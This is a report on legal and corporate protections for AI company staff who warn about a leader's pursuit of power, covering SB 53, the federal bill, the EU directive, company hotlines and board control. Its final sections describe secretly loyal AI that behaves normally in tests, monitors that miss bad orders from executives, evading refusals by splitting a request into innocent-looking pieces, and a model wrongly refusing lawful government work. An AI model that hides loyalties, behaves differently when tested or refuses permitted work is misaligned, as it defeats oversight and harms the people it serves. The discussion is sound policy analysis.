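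Kim lost his job before SB 53 took effect. His complaint, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight's *Devin Kim vs. X.AI Corp. and Space Exploration Technologies Corp* (2026), leads with section 1102.5, which is about breaches of law. His lawyers therefore had to present his worry about humanity as a prediction of lawbreaking. They wrote that xAI's neglect of safety "virtually guaranteed" the company would commit unlawful acts, from fomenting discrimination to spreading weapons of mass destruction. xAI can reply that nobody had yet broken a law when Kim complained. If the court accepts his argument, the law will protect engineers in California when they warn about a much wider range of future dangers, but they will still have to connect a warning about a leader's ambition to some breach of law.

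### The federal bill

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with bipartisan support. It would cover more people than SB 53. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that it extends to former employees and independent contractors, and that they would not have to prove anyone broke the law. The bill (U.S. Congress, 2025) would forbid employers to dismiss, demote, threaten, blacklist or harass them for a protected report.

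According to the National Whistleblower Center, which campaigns for whistleblowers, the bill would let people report a security failure that might allow someone to steal AI technology, or an "AI violation". That term covers breaches of federal law on AI and failures to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger from AI to public safety, public health or national security. The bill has no threshold of 50 victims and does not require the danger to come from a runaway model.

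The dinner remark would probably still not be protected, because it is not specific. But suppose the engineer also knew that one man could command every robot the company had sold, and that the board had done nothing about it. She could describe that as a danger to national security without claiming that he had broken any law. Of all the American texts about AI, this one comes closest to covering a concern about motives, provided she has evidence of what he can do.

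The bill has not become law. PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* lists it as still in a Senate committee in June 2026, and there is no sign that it had moved by early December. In a September letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups listed whistleblower protection among the measures that deserved attention, but did not include it in their minimum demands. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Republican senators blocked attempts that month to fast-track two AI safety bills. If Congress does not pass the bill before its session ends in early January 2027, a member will have to reintroduce it.

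Congress could also weaken California's protections. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft Senate bill would override state AI laws. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, so a broad override might include its whistleblower section. That would leave staff with section 1102.5, which is not specifically about AI.

### Europe and New York

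The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain areas, including product safety and financial services. Since 2 August 2026 it has also covered breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI. The directive also protects workers who report a reasonable suspicion of a breach that hasn't happened yet but is very likely to, or an act that technically complies with the rules but defeats their purpose.

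The directive allows more kinds of disclosure than the American laws. Companies with 50 or more workers must have an internal reporting channel, but workers can go straight to the authorities instead. They can go public if their earlier reports produced no proper action in time, or if they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public. This rule on going public is close to the fourth request in the "Right to Warn" letter.

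The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, opened an online reporting tool in November 2025. The tool accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language and lets the office ask follow-up questions without learning who sent the report. An engineer in California could also use it, but she could not count on the directive to protect her if her American employer then fired her, because national laws in the EU mostly protect people who work there.

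Under the directive, a whistleblower's own motives don't affect whether she is protected, so an engineer with a grudge qualifies if she had reasonable grounds for her report. This is a sensible way to handle the mixed motives that Beri and Baker found among famous whistleblowers. But the report must still concern an actual or likely breach, and no article of the AI Act makes wanting power unlawful.

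Like SB 53, New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. An early draft had a whistleblower section, but the signed law does not. Workers in New York rely instead on section 740 of the state's Labor Law, which covers private employers in every industry. It protects reports of any activity, policy or practice that a worker reasonably believes is illegal or poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. An employee can therefore report a lawful but dangerous robot, even if she works in sales and the robot could hurt only one person at a time. Her report must still concern an activity, policy or practice, so section 740 would not cover a report that describes only what her boss said he wanted.

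### The securities complaint about OpenAI

Securities law offers another route when a company has raised money from investors. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bars anyone from impeding a person from contacting SEC staff about a possible breach of securities law. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement counts as impeding. A contract can break the rule even if it has not stopped anyone from reporting, and the rule also applies to private companies. In 2023, the SEC fined Monolith Resources, a private energy company, $225,000 because its exit agreements required departing staff to give up their right to whistleblower awards.

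In July 2024, anonymous whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI under the same rule. According to their letter, which The Washington Post obtained, OpenAI's agreements had made staff waive these awards and get the company's consent before giving information to federal authorities. They also complained that the non-disparagement terms had no exception for reporting securities violations. OpenAI replied that its whistleblower policy safeguarded employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and pointed to changes it had already made to its exit papers. The SEC seldom comments on such complaints, and no penalty seems to have followed.

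The complaint was about whether OpenAI's staff could talk to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose job is to protect investors. The SEC could do little with a report that Altman wanted too much power, unless he had told investors something false about it. The Supreme Court ruled in 2018 that the main federal law protecting SEC whistleblowers from retaliation applies only to people who have already reported to the SEC. A worker at a private company who has told only her manager would therefore have to rely mostly on state law.

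AIWI (2026), a group that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add a rule modelled on 21F-17 to the federal AI bill. The rule would bar employers from using contracts to discourage reports about AI dangers, even if the reports didn't concern investors.

### Criticising the boss together

US workers can also get protection by complaining as a group. Section 7 of the National Labor Relations Act covers employees who act together to improve or protect their situation at work, even if they have no union and their employer has broken no law. That makes it promising for people who distrust their boss, and some SpaceX staff tested it.

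In summer 2022, SpaceX employees circulated an open letter that called Musk's public behaviour a source of distraction and embarrassment. They asked the company to distance itself from his posts and reaffirm its harassment policies. SpaceX fired nine people involved, according to *SpaceX Loses Appeal to Force Sexual Harassment Lawsuit Into Private Arbitration* (McKay, 2026). International Employment Lawyer reports that, according to the engineers, the company called the letter an "extremist act". SpaceX maintained that it had fired them for breaking company policies.

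Eight of them filed charges with the National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the agency that enforces the act. In January 2024, one of its regional directors issued a complaint accusing SpaceX of illegally interrogating, surveilling and retaliating against workers, according to Eidelson and Grush (2024). The board issues a complaint only after a preliminary investigation finds merit in the charges, but no judge ever ruled on these accusations.

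SpaceX fought the case with two arguments, according to the law firm Proskauer. It argued that the board was unconstitutional because the president could not freely dismiss its members and judges. In August 2025 a federal appeals court found that this was probably right and upheld orders that halted the case. SpaceX also argued that it was a transport company, which would put it under the law for railways and airlines. The board's general counsel rejected that argument, but she lost her job in January 2025, and her acting successor asked the National Mediation Board, the agency for railways and airlines, for its view. In January 2026 the agency answered that SpaceX was covered by that law because "space transport includes air travel".

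The NLRB dismissed the case on 9 February 2026, despite the engineers' argument that SpaceX, unlike an airline, carries only "hand-picked customers". The docket, in the NLRB's *Space Exploration Technologies Corporation*, shows an appeal in March and a denial letter on 26 May, and lists the case as closed. The charges ended after more than three years without a decision on whether SpaceX could lawfully fire people for criticising Musk. The board also signalled that it would stay out of future cases against the company, according to Insurance Journal's *Labor Board Gives Up Oversight of Musk’s SpaceX* (2026). It is unclear whether that would include cases involving staff at xAI, which SpaceX now owns.

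The engineers have had more success in an ordinary court. In 2024 the eight sued, claiming that Musk ordered their dismissal and that his conduct fostered a sexist culture. SpaceX denies the allegations. It tried to move the case to private arbitration, which the engineers had agreed to in their contracts, but the Ninth Circuit refused on 10 November 2026 (Brittain, 2026, *SpaceX must face sex-bias claims after appeals court rejects arbitration request*). By two votes to one, the judges applied a 2022 federal law that lets people with sexual harassment claims avoid arbitration. SpaceX may still ask the full court to reconsider.

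They are in open court because of what they complained about. If the letter had objected to how much control Musk wanted over AI, the 2022 law would not have applied and the arbitration clauses probably would have. Arbitration is private, whereas most of the emails that show what people at Google, Uber and OpenAI thought of their leaders became public through lawsuits.

Protection under labour law also depends on what the complaint is about. Section 7 covers complaints connected with work, such as harassment, pay or safety. In 1953 the Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of television station technicians who handed out leaflets that attacked the quality of the station's programmes but did not link the criticism to their labour dispute. Engineers who object to the robots' purpose would face the same difficulty, although they could say that they refuse, for their own safety, to work beside machines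 that one man can turn against them.

The act does not protect supervisors. In 2022 Yao Yue, an engineering leader at X, told colleagues in a post about Musk, "Don't resign, let him fire you", and lost her job shortly afterwards. A labour judge rejected her claim because she was a supervisor, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk's X Sues Former Engineer Alleging Trade Secret Theft*. The people who hear a leader's private plans are often senior enough to be supervisors, so the act tends not to protect those with the best evidence.

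### The engineer's position, one fact at a time

Suppose the engineer from the dinner works in California for a private robot maker that has 300 staff and also sells in Europe. On the night of the remark, no whistleblower law protects her. If she and two colleagues signed a letter about the remark, labour law would probably not protect them either, unless they tied the remark to their working conditions.

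If the leader also tells investors that a customer has ordered 10,000 robots when it has ordered 100, he has probably committed fraud, and she can report it under section 1102.5 or to the SEC. The lie has nothing to do with her real fear, and most people would consider it less alarming, but reporting it can help her. If she sends one email about both the false order and the remark, and he fires her, the company has to prove that it would have fired her even without the part about the order.

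In a different version he is honest with investors but hides a test in which a robot swung hard enough to kill a worker. This resembles Gruendel's claims against Figure. California protects employees who complain about unsafe workplaces, so she would have a strong case. SB 53 would probably not help even if the company trained a frontier model, since a robot hitting one person falls far short of the law's threshold of 50 victims.

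Finally, suppose he does none of that but orders her team to build the hidden command that overrides the customer. Selling a robot with a secret override would probably break laws on deceiving consumers, and using the override could break laws on computer intrusion. She could report the order, but the company might reply that nobody had broken any law yet. Her right to refuse might be more useful, because it covers work that would lead to a violation.

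The table's entries for SB 53 apply if she has a safety job at a frontier developer, and its entries for the directive apply if she works in the EU. These are the circumstances in which each law is most likely to protect her.

| What she reports | California's general law | SB 53 | Federal AI bill, if passed | EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He wants to control the world | No protection | No protection | No protection | No protection |
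| He lied to investors about orders | Yes | No | Doubtful | Only if he broke EU financial rules |
| He hid a test of a robot that could kill a worker | Yes | Only if more than 50 victims or $1 billion in damage is a real risk | Probably | Probably |
| He ordered a secret override | Probably, and she can refuse to build it | Arguable | Probably, if the danger is specific | Probably |

In every column, protection begins when the leader does something or tells someone else to do it. His first act closely related to what he said at dinner is the order to build the override, which came six months after the dinner in the original example.

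### Whether the law should cover motives

The main argument for wider protection is that a law that applies only after a leader commits a crime may protect the warning too late. Staff also know things before anyone else. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation made this point in support of the federal bill, saying that employees have "firsthand knowledge" of practices that may endanger the public (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025). Lawmakers cannot list every dangerous plan in advance, particularly for a technology that changes every few months.

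Employers would object that such a law invites abuse. An employee who expects to be fired for poor work could first write a memo about her boss's hunger for power, so that firing her would look like retaliation. People can abuse the existing laws in the same way, but an investigator can check whether a robot punched a refrigerator. If the memo reports a remark the boss made at dinner, the investigator can at most check whether he made it, not what motive lay behind it.

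When courts judge intentions, as in fraud and discrimination cases, they ask what someone meant by something he did, and the act limits the possible answers. But a court deciding whether an engineer had reasonable cause to believe that her boss wanted to rule the world would have little to go on except his jokes and her impression of him. If courts heard such cases, leaders would also learn to keep quiet, and everyone would lose the few warnings they now get.

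Trade secrets justify limiting whom staff can tell more than they justify limiting what staff can report. A document that shows who can command a company's robots may also show how to hack them. Federal law already gives workers immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to an official or a lawyer to report a suspected breach of the law. That immunity doesn't cover a worker who reports a frightening but lawful plan. Congress could extend it to reports of serious dangers and still let companies sue people who give designs to a competitor. AIWI proposes protecting public disclosure when other routes have failed or the danger is serious and imminent. That carries more risk, because nobody can take back a published secret.

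Even under a generous law, retaliation would be hard to prove. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said her departure was unrelated to her concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues note that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal was retaliation. SB 53 shifts the burden of proof, which would help in cases like this and would be worth copying even in laws that don't widen what they cover.

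Lawmakers could avoid judging motives by protecting reports about how much control a leader has. The law would protect a worker who reasonably believed that one person could command a powerful AI system, or a large fleet of robots, without anyone else being able to stop him. She would not have to show that he wanted to misuse it, and an investigator could check her claim by looking at who holds the passwords. Sutskever and Brockman took much the same approach in 2017 when they raised concerns about Musk's control. The law would need a threshold for how powerful the system is, because many small companies have a founder who controls everything. Some worrying cases would fall just below any threshold lawmakers chose.

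## What companies do to bring such concerns to light

AI companies can let their staff report much more than the law protects. A company could promise the engineer from the dinner that she won't lose her job for telling an outside director about her boss's remark, although no whistleblower law would cover her. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Musk's xAI all have some kind of internal reporting channel, and SB 53 requires the larger frontier developers to run an anonymous one. None of the five seems to have designed a channel for worries about a leader's motives, though OpenAI's policy covers more of these worries than the engineer might expect.

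### What staff can report, and to whom

OpenAI has published the most detailed policy. It says its anonymous hotline, the Integrity Line, opened in April 2024, a month before Vox revealed the company's exit agreements. Under the policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted in January, staff can report misconduct, which means breaking a law or company policy or endangering people at work. They can also report an "AI Safety Concern", which is any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule.

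If the engineer worked there, she could hardly call her boss's remark misconduct, but she could report one man's ability to command every robot as a safety concern. OpenAI also tells staff who disagree with a decision to ask whether it was "made with good intent". It says that if the decision was also well reasoned and properly debated, disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong. An employee who doubts the leader's intent would presumably answer no, which gives her a reason to speak up.

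OpenAI's Compliance team runs the company's reporting hotline and aims to acknowledge a misconduct report within two business days. An investigator then takes the findings to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome. If the report is about the chief executive, it is hard to see who that manager would be. OpenAI says it may notify the board's audit committee of serious allegations, but does not promise to. Safety concerns are reviewed but not formally investigated, and Compliance decides whether to pass them to senior leadership, an internal safety group or a board committee. In 2023, Sutskever avoided all such steps by emailing the directors himself.

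Anthropic has published only part of its rules for reporting misconduct. The public policy covers suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. AIWI says that other misconduct falls under internal policies and that staff can report anonymously through an outside system. Anthropic also lists an emergency alert system and a general forum for safety suggestions. In March 2026, it announced a way for employees to ask informally about a possible breach, which should help people who are not sure they have seen one.

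The value of a channel for reporting breaches depends on the company's rules, and Anthropic changes its own often. It issued version 3.0 of its scaling policy in February 2026, and by July Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) was at version 3.4. Most of the changes after version 3.0 were small, and one strengthened outside review. But version 3.0 itself weakened an earlier commitment to pause, so an employee who thought Anthropic ought to pause may have been able to report a breach in January but not in March.

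The other three companies publish less. The table shows the position at each company, based mainly on documents and survey answers from the first half of 2026.

| Company | Published policy | What staff can report | Who receives a report about the chief executive | Anonymity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Full | Misconduct, and any risk of harm from its AI | Compliance, which may involve the board | Yes |
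| Anthropic | Only for breaches of its scaling policy | Those breaches; internal policies cover the rest | No separate route published | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | None of its own; Google's code of conduct is public | Breaches of the code, and AI safety problems | A separate route exists, by Google's account | Unclear |
| Meta | A summary in its code of conduct | Misconduct; a channel for AI risks is in development | No separate route published | Yes, for the planned AI channel |
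| xAI | None | Breaches of law and some other concerns, by its own account | No separate route published | Unclear |

Meta plans to send every report from its new channel to its internal governance function, its chief AI officer and its director of alignment and risk. These are sensible people to tell about a dangerous model, but much less suitable for a complaint about Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive they all work for. xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced technology, that it has a policy but keeps it private.

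None of the five seems to publish how many reports it receives or what happens to them, although Microsoft, Volkswagen and Siemens do so every year. There is therefore no public record of anyone using these channels to report a leader, or of the result. Staff may not trust the channels, they may have had nothing to report, or directors may have dealt with complaints quietly.

### How outsiders grade the policies

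The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, drawn mostly from international standards and the EU directive. The evidence came from public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. These are the overall scores and the items that matter most for a complaint about a leader.

| | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Meta | xAI |
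|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall average | 5.7 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 4.7 | 1.0 |
| Separate route for reports about executives or directors | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Two-way contact with anonymous reporters | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Protection for going to the media as a last resort | 0 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Exceptions to non-disparagement and secrecy agreements | 9 | 9 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Measuring whether the system works | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

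OpenAI's score of 0 for two-way contact looks wrong, because its policy states that the hotline lets the company communicate with people while they stay anonymous. Its 10 for a separate executive route is also doubtful. According to AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), the same policy contains no separate process for misconduct by senior leaders. The score may reflect OpenAI's answer in the Future of Life Institute questionnaire that staff can report to a board member or board committee. The policy that employees read does not list the board among the places to take a concern.

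Missing information also scored 0, so a company with a good but secret policy would do badly. This scoring is defensible, since outsiders cannot rely on a promise they have never seen, but it means the gap between xAI and the others is partly a difference in openness. The differences of a few tenths among the top three mean very little.

In the questionnaire, OpenAI ticked most of the listed concerns as explicitly covered by its policy, but it did not tick misleading outsiders about what its AI can do or how it behaves behind the scenes. It also did not tick former employees as people it protects from retaliation, although its policy does protect them in the EU. Much of the evidence about Altman concerns his candour, and a good deal of it came from people who had left the company.

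A panel of seven experts also gave the companies letter grades for the index. For governance and accountability, which includes ownership as well as whistleblowing, Anthropic got a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. The panel was not obviously biased against Musk, since one member, Stuart Russell, had been his expert witness that spring.

AIWI found that OpenAI had at least partly adopted 8 of its 13 recommendations, including 3 of the 5 that AIWI considered critical. AIWI still advises staff at any AI company to see an independent lawyer before reporting something serious, because the company's lawyers must act for the company. In support, it cites research that found that people who reported internally account for over 90 percent of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because nearly all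 employees report internally first and would make up most of the retaliation cases even if internal and external reporting were equally risky.

Little is known about what AI staff think of these policies. AIWI says it has evidence that many do not know, understand or trust them, but gives no figures with the claim. The Future of Life Institute suggests that companies publish an anonymous survey in which at least 70 percent of staff agree that they can raise safety concerns without fear. None of the five companies seems to have done so. The institute's own survey questioned companies, which have a reason to describe their hotlines favorably.

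A prospective whistleblower could learn more from how each company has treated its critics. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, from promoting her memoir or disparaging the company, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. An engineer at Google DeepMind claims that the company unfairly dismissed him after he protested against its military AI work for Israel. Google disputes his claim. The index lists no publicly reported retaliation at Anthropic since the summer of 2025, but public cases don't show how many people at any of these companies kept quiet.

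### Who can remove the leader

A report about a chief executive is useful only if it reaches someone who can overrule him. At OpenAI, that is still a board controlled by a nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, which must by law consider a stated mission as well as profit. According to Delaware News (2025), the state's attorney general allowed the change on condition that the foundation alone could appoint the corporation's directors and could also remove them.

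Under the agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025), the foundation keeps its power to choose the board for as long as it holds a special class of stock called Class N. Bracy (2026) points out in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* that the foundation could therefore sell its 26 percent stake in the business and still choose the board. Bracy, a critic of the restructuring, sees this as a matter for securities regulators. For someone worried about Altman, the arrangement has an advantage, because the foundation could sell its stake to raise money without losing its authority.

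The foundation can also halt the release of a model. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed OpenAI's original plan, calls the result a substantial improvement but still contrary to the charity's mission. In September, Not For Private Gain (2026) noted that OpenAI would soon have to publish its first report on the new arrangement. There is no public record of the foundation blocking a release or removing a director. It is unclear whether the foundation had any part in shelving the model that failed OpenAI's safety tests that autumn.

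The main weakness is that the directors largely supervise themselves. When the restructuring took effect, nearly all the foundation's directors, including Altman, also sat on the corporation's board. Staff and investors got him reinstated in 2023, and the new structure does nothing to stop them from trying again. A stock market listing would add more investors with views on his leadership, though Altman has ruled one out for 2026, according to Revell (2026) in *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026 amid AI safety concerns*.

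Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026. *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Anthropic's founders together keep 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, while the Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint most of the directors. The trustees have no financial stake in the company, and they choose new trustees in consultation with Anthropic. They cannot dismiss Dario Amodei themselves, but they can choose directors who would.

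The trust has clearer access to information than it used to. Since April 2026, Anthropic has had to brief the trustees regularly, and they can request an outside review of its reports on model risks and approve the reviewers. But the trustees still get most of their information from the management they may one day have to judge, and Anthropic's published policy gives employees no direct way to contact them.

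Before the listing, the Future of Life Institute described "failsafe" provisions that let a large enough majority of shareholders change the arrangement. If these survived and the founders' shares count towards the vote, weakening the trust would require votes from both the founders and other shareholders. The trust would then be better protected from impatient investors than from founders with many allies. It has appointed directors, including the Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in 2025, but there is no public record of it removing one or opposing Amodei.

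Google DeepMind has no such body. Its head, Demis Hassabis, whom Musk once suspected of planning an AGI dictatorship, works for Google's parent company, Alphabet, which could replace him like any other division head. Google's co-founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, are much more secure because together they have long held a majority of Alphabet's votes. Zuckerberg holds a majority at Meta by himself. These founders can vote out directors who object to what they want.

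Musk's position is stronger still. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and filed to go public that spring. investingLive (2026) puts his share of the votes at 85.1 percent, while Fortune (2026) puts it at 79 percent, with 42 percent of the equity. The difference hardly matters. Wang and Binnie reported for Reuters that only holders of the special Class B shares can remove him as chief executive or chairman, and that he controls those shares. SpaceX's *S-1/A*, a filing for investors, discloses that he will control the election of most of the board. The investor group CII (2026) objected that Class B holders would elect 51 percent of the directors as long as any Class B share existed.

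Musk told Tesla's investors that he did not want to be impossible to fire, but he has roughly that position at SpaceX. Founders usually argue that such control protects long-term projects from impatient shareholders, and people who dislike the terms do not have to buy the shares. But employees who fear what Musk might do with AI get no vote.

### Fewer helpers, fewer witnesses

Hotlines and boards both depend on someone who knows about a problem and is willing to report it. If AI can replace a leader's human helpers, as Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025), there may be fewer such people. In one scenario they describe, a leader makes an AI secretly loyal to him, so that it behaves normally in tests but serves him when it matters, and then uses it to build later systems with the same loyalty. In another, he keeps the most capable models to himself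 and runs thousands of copies as strategists and hackers before anyone outside knows the models exist.

Their argument is mainly about power, but everyone who can refuse to help a would-be dictator can also talk. Suppose a plan needs 50 people, and each independently has a 5 percent chance of reporting it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95^50, or about 8 percent. If AI reduces the number of people needed to three, that chance rises to about 86 percent. These numbers are only illustrative, because real conspirators would choose loyal helpers, and one person speaking up often encourages others.

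In the original example, the engineer learned about the hidden command because her boss needed her team to build it. If he could have given the job to an AI, she would have known only about the remark at dinner.

In February 2025, someone changed the hidden instructions for xAI's chatbot, Grok, so that it suppressed unflattering mentions of Donald Trump and xAI's owner, Elon Musk. Another change in May led it to make racially charged statements. xAI called both changes unauthorised and began to publish the instructions, according to the Future of Life Institute. These were minor incidents, and there is no sign that Musk ordered either change. Because the instructions were in plain text, the changes were much easier to find than a bias trained into the model itself would be.

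Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose that companies give their models rules against helping with coups, and that these rules also apply to the companies' own executives. Outside auditors would look for secret loyalties in the models, and companies would keep records of how insiders use the most powerful systems. More than one group would have access to those systems, so that no leader had capabilities that everyone else lacked.

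The proposals have drawbacks. Sharing a model that can plan a coup also gives more people the chance to misuse it. If the extra access goes to a government, a president might abuse it, which the three also worry about. Auditors may be unable to find a well-hidden loyalty, and a leader who controls the records can edit them. The argument's premises are also open to doubt. Running data centres and factories still takes many people, and Hubinger's warning that Anthropic has no plan yet to align superintelligence suggests that a leader might lose control of his AI army before he could use it.

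Some companies already have safeguards that could help bring such concerns to light. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that an AI monitor reads the full history of its standard internal coding agents, including their reasoning. The monitor raises an alert when an agent acts against the user's intentions or the company's policies. But OpenAI built it to catch disobedient AI, so it might not raise an alert if an agent carried out a bad order from Altman, unless the order broke a written policy. Anthropic protects its models with two-party controls, which should stop one person from accessing them alone. There is no public record of either safeguard catching an executive.

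### Rules that tell models to refuse

Anthropic has gone furthest in telling its models not to help with a power grab. It trains its Claude models on a document it calls a constitution, which it rewrote in January 2026. One of the document's few absolute rules forbids Claude to help any person or group seize illegitimate and extreme control over society, the military or the economy. The document says this applies to Anthropic too. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the people gaining it are using a fair process, can be held to account, and are acting openly.

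Anthropic's reasoning is close to that of *AI-enabled coups*, and it wants Claude to be one of the many hands that refuse. A human who refuses can also call a journalist, but for now Anthropic tells Claude to rule out reporting human wrongdoing to outsiders on its own initiative, because it does not yet trust the model's judgement and society has no system for handling such reports. This is a reasonable precaution against false accusations, since Claude talks to millions of people. It also means that, even if every rule works, a leader who asks Claude for help with a coup should get a refusal but need not fear that Claude will expose him.

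OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. The December 2025 version lists among its red lines human control of AI and a commitment not to let anyone use OpenAI's models to undermine people's autonomy or their participation in civic life. These would rule out much of what a dictator might want. But the Spec reads mainly as OpenAI's promise about how it will let people use its models, and is less explicit than Anthropic's document about models refusing their developer. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including human agency, within firm boundaries that OpenAI sets.

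As of June 2026, the Future of Life Institute found no detailed account from Google DeepMind of how its models should behave. Meta had promised one but not published it. xAI publishes many of Grok's instructions, but they are much narrower than a full account.

The evidence that models follow these rules is thin. OpenAI publishes test prompts that measure how well its models follow the Spec, and both companies test for harmful behaviour before a release. Such tests can show that a model refuses to help a stranger plan a coup. No published test seems to cover a chief executive who uses his normal access and splits the job into many innocent-looking pieces. A real attempt would probably look like that, and a model that saw only one piece might have no reason to object. Models can also sometimes tell that they are being tested, so a refusal in a test is weaker evidence than a refusal in real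 use. There is no public record of a model refusing an executive's request for illegitimate power.

The rules could also lead a model to wrongly refuse to help an elected government with an unpopular but lawful emergency measure because it resembled a seizure of power. Anthropic limits the damage by telling Claude to decline such work without sabotaging it or resisting correction. Some people will still dislike a company's software deciding which governments are legitimate.

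A more basic limit is that the companies write the rules and can change them. No published rule seems to require Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation to approve changes. A leader who wanted a more obedient model would not have to edit the public text, because Anthropic's constitution covers only its mainstream models and the company also trains specialised ones. OpenAI and Meta told the Future of Life Institute that they had given outside testers "helpful-only" or base models, which lack the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests. Safety researchers need these versions to test the worst a model can do. An executive with access to one would not have to overcome any refusals, so an engineer who wants to judge how much protection the rules give needs to know who has access.
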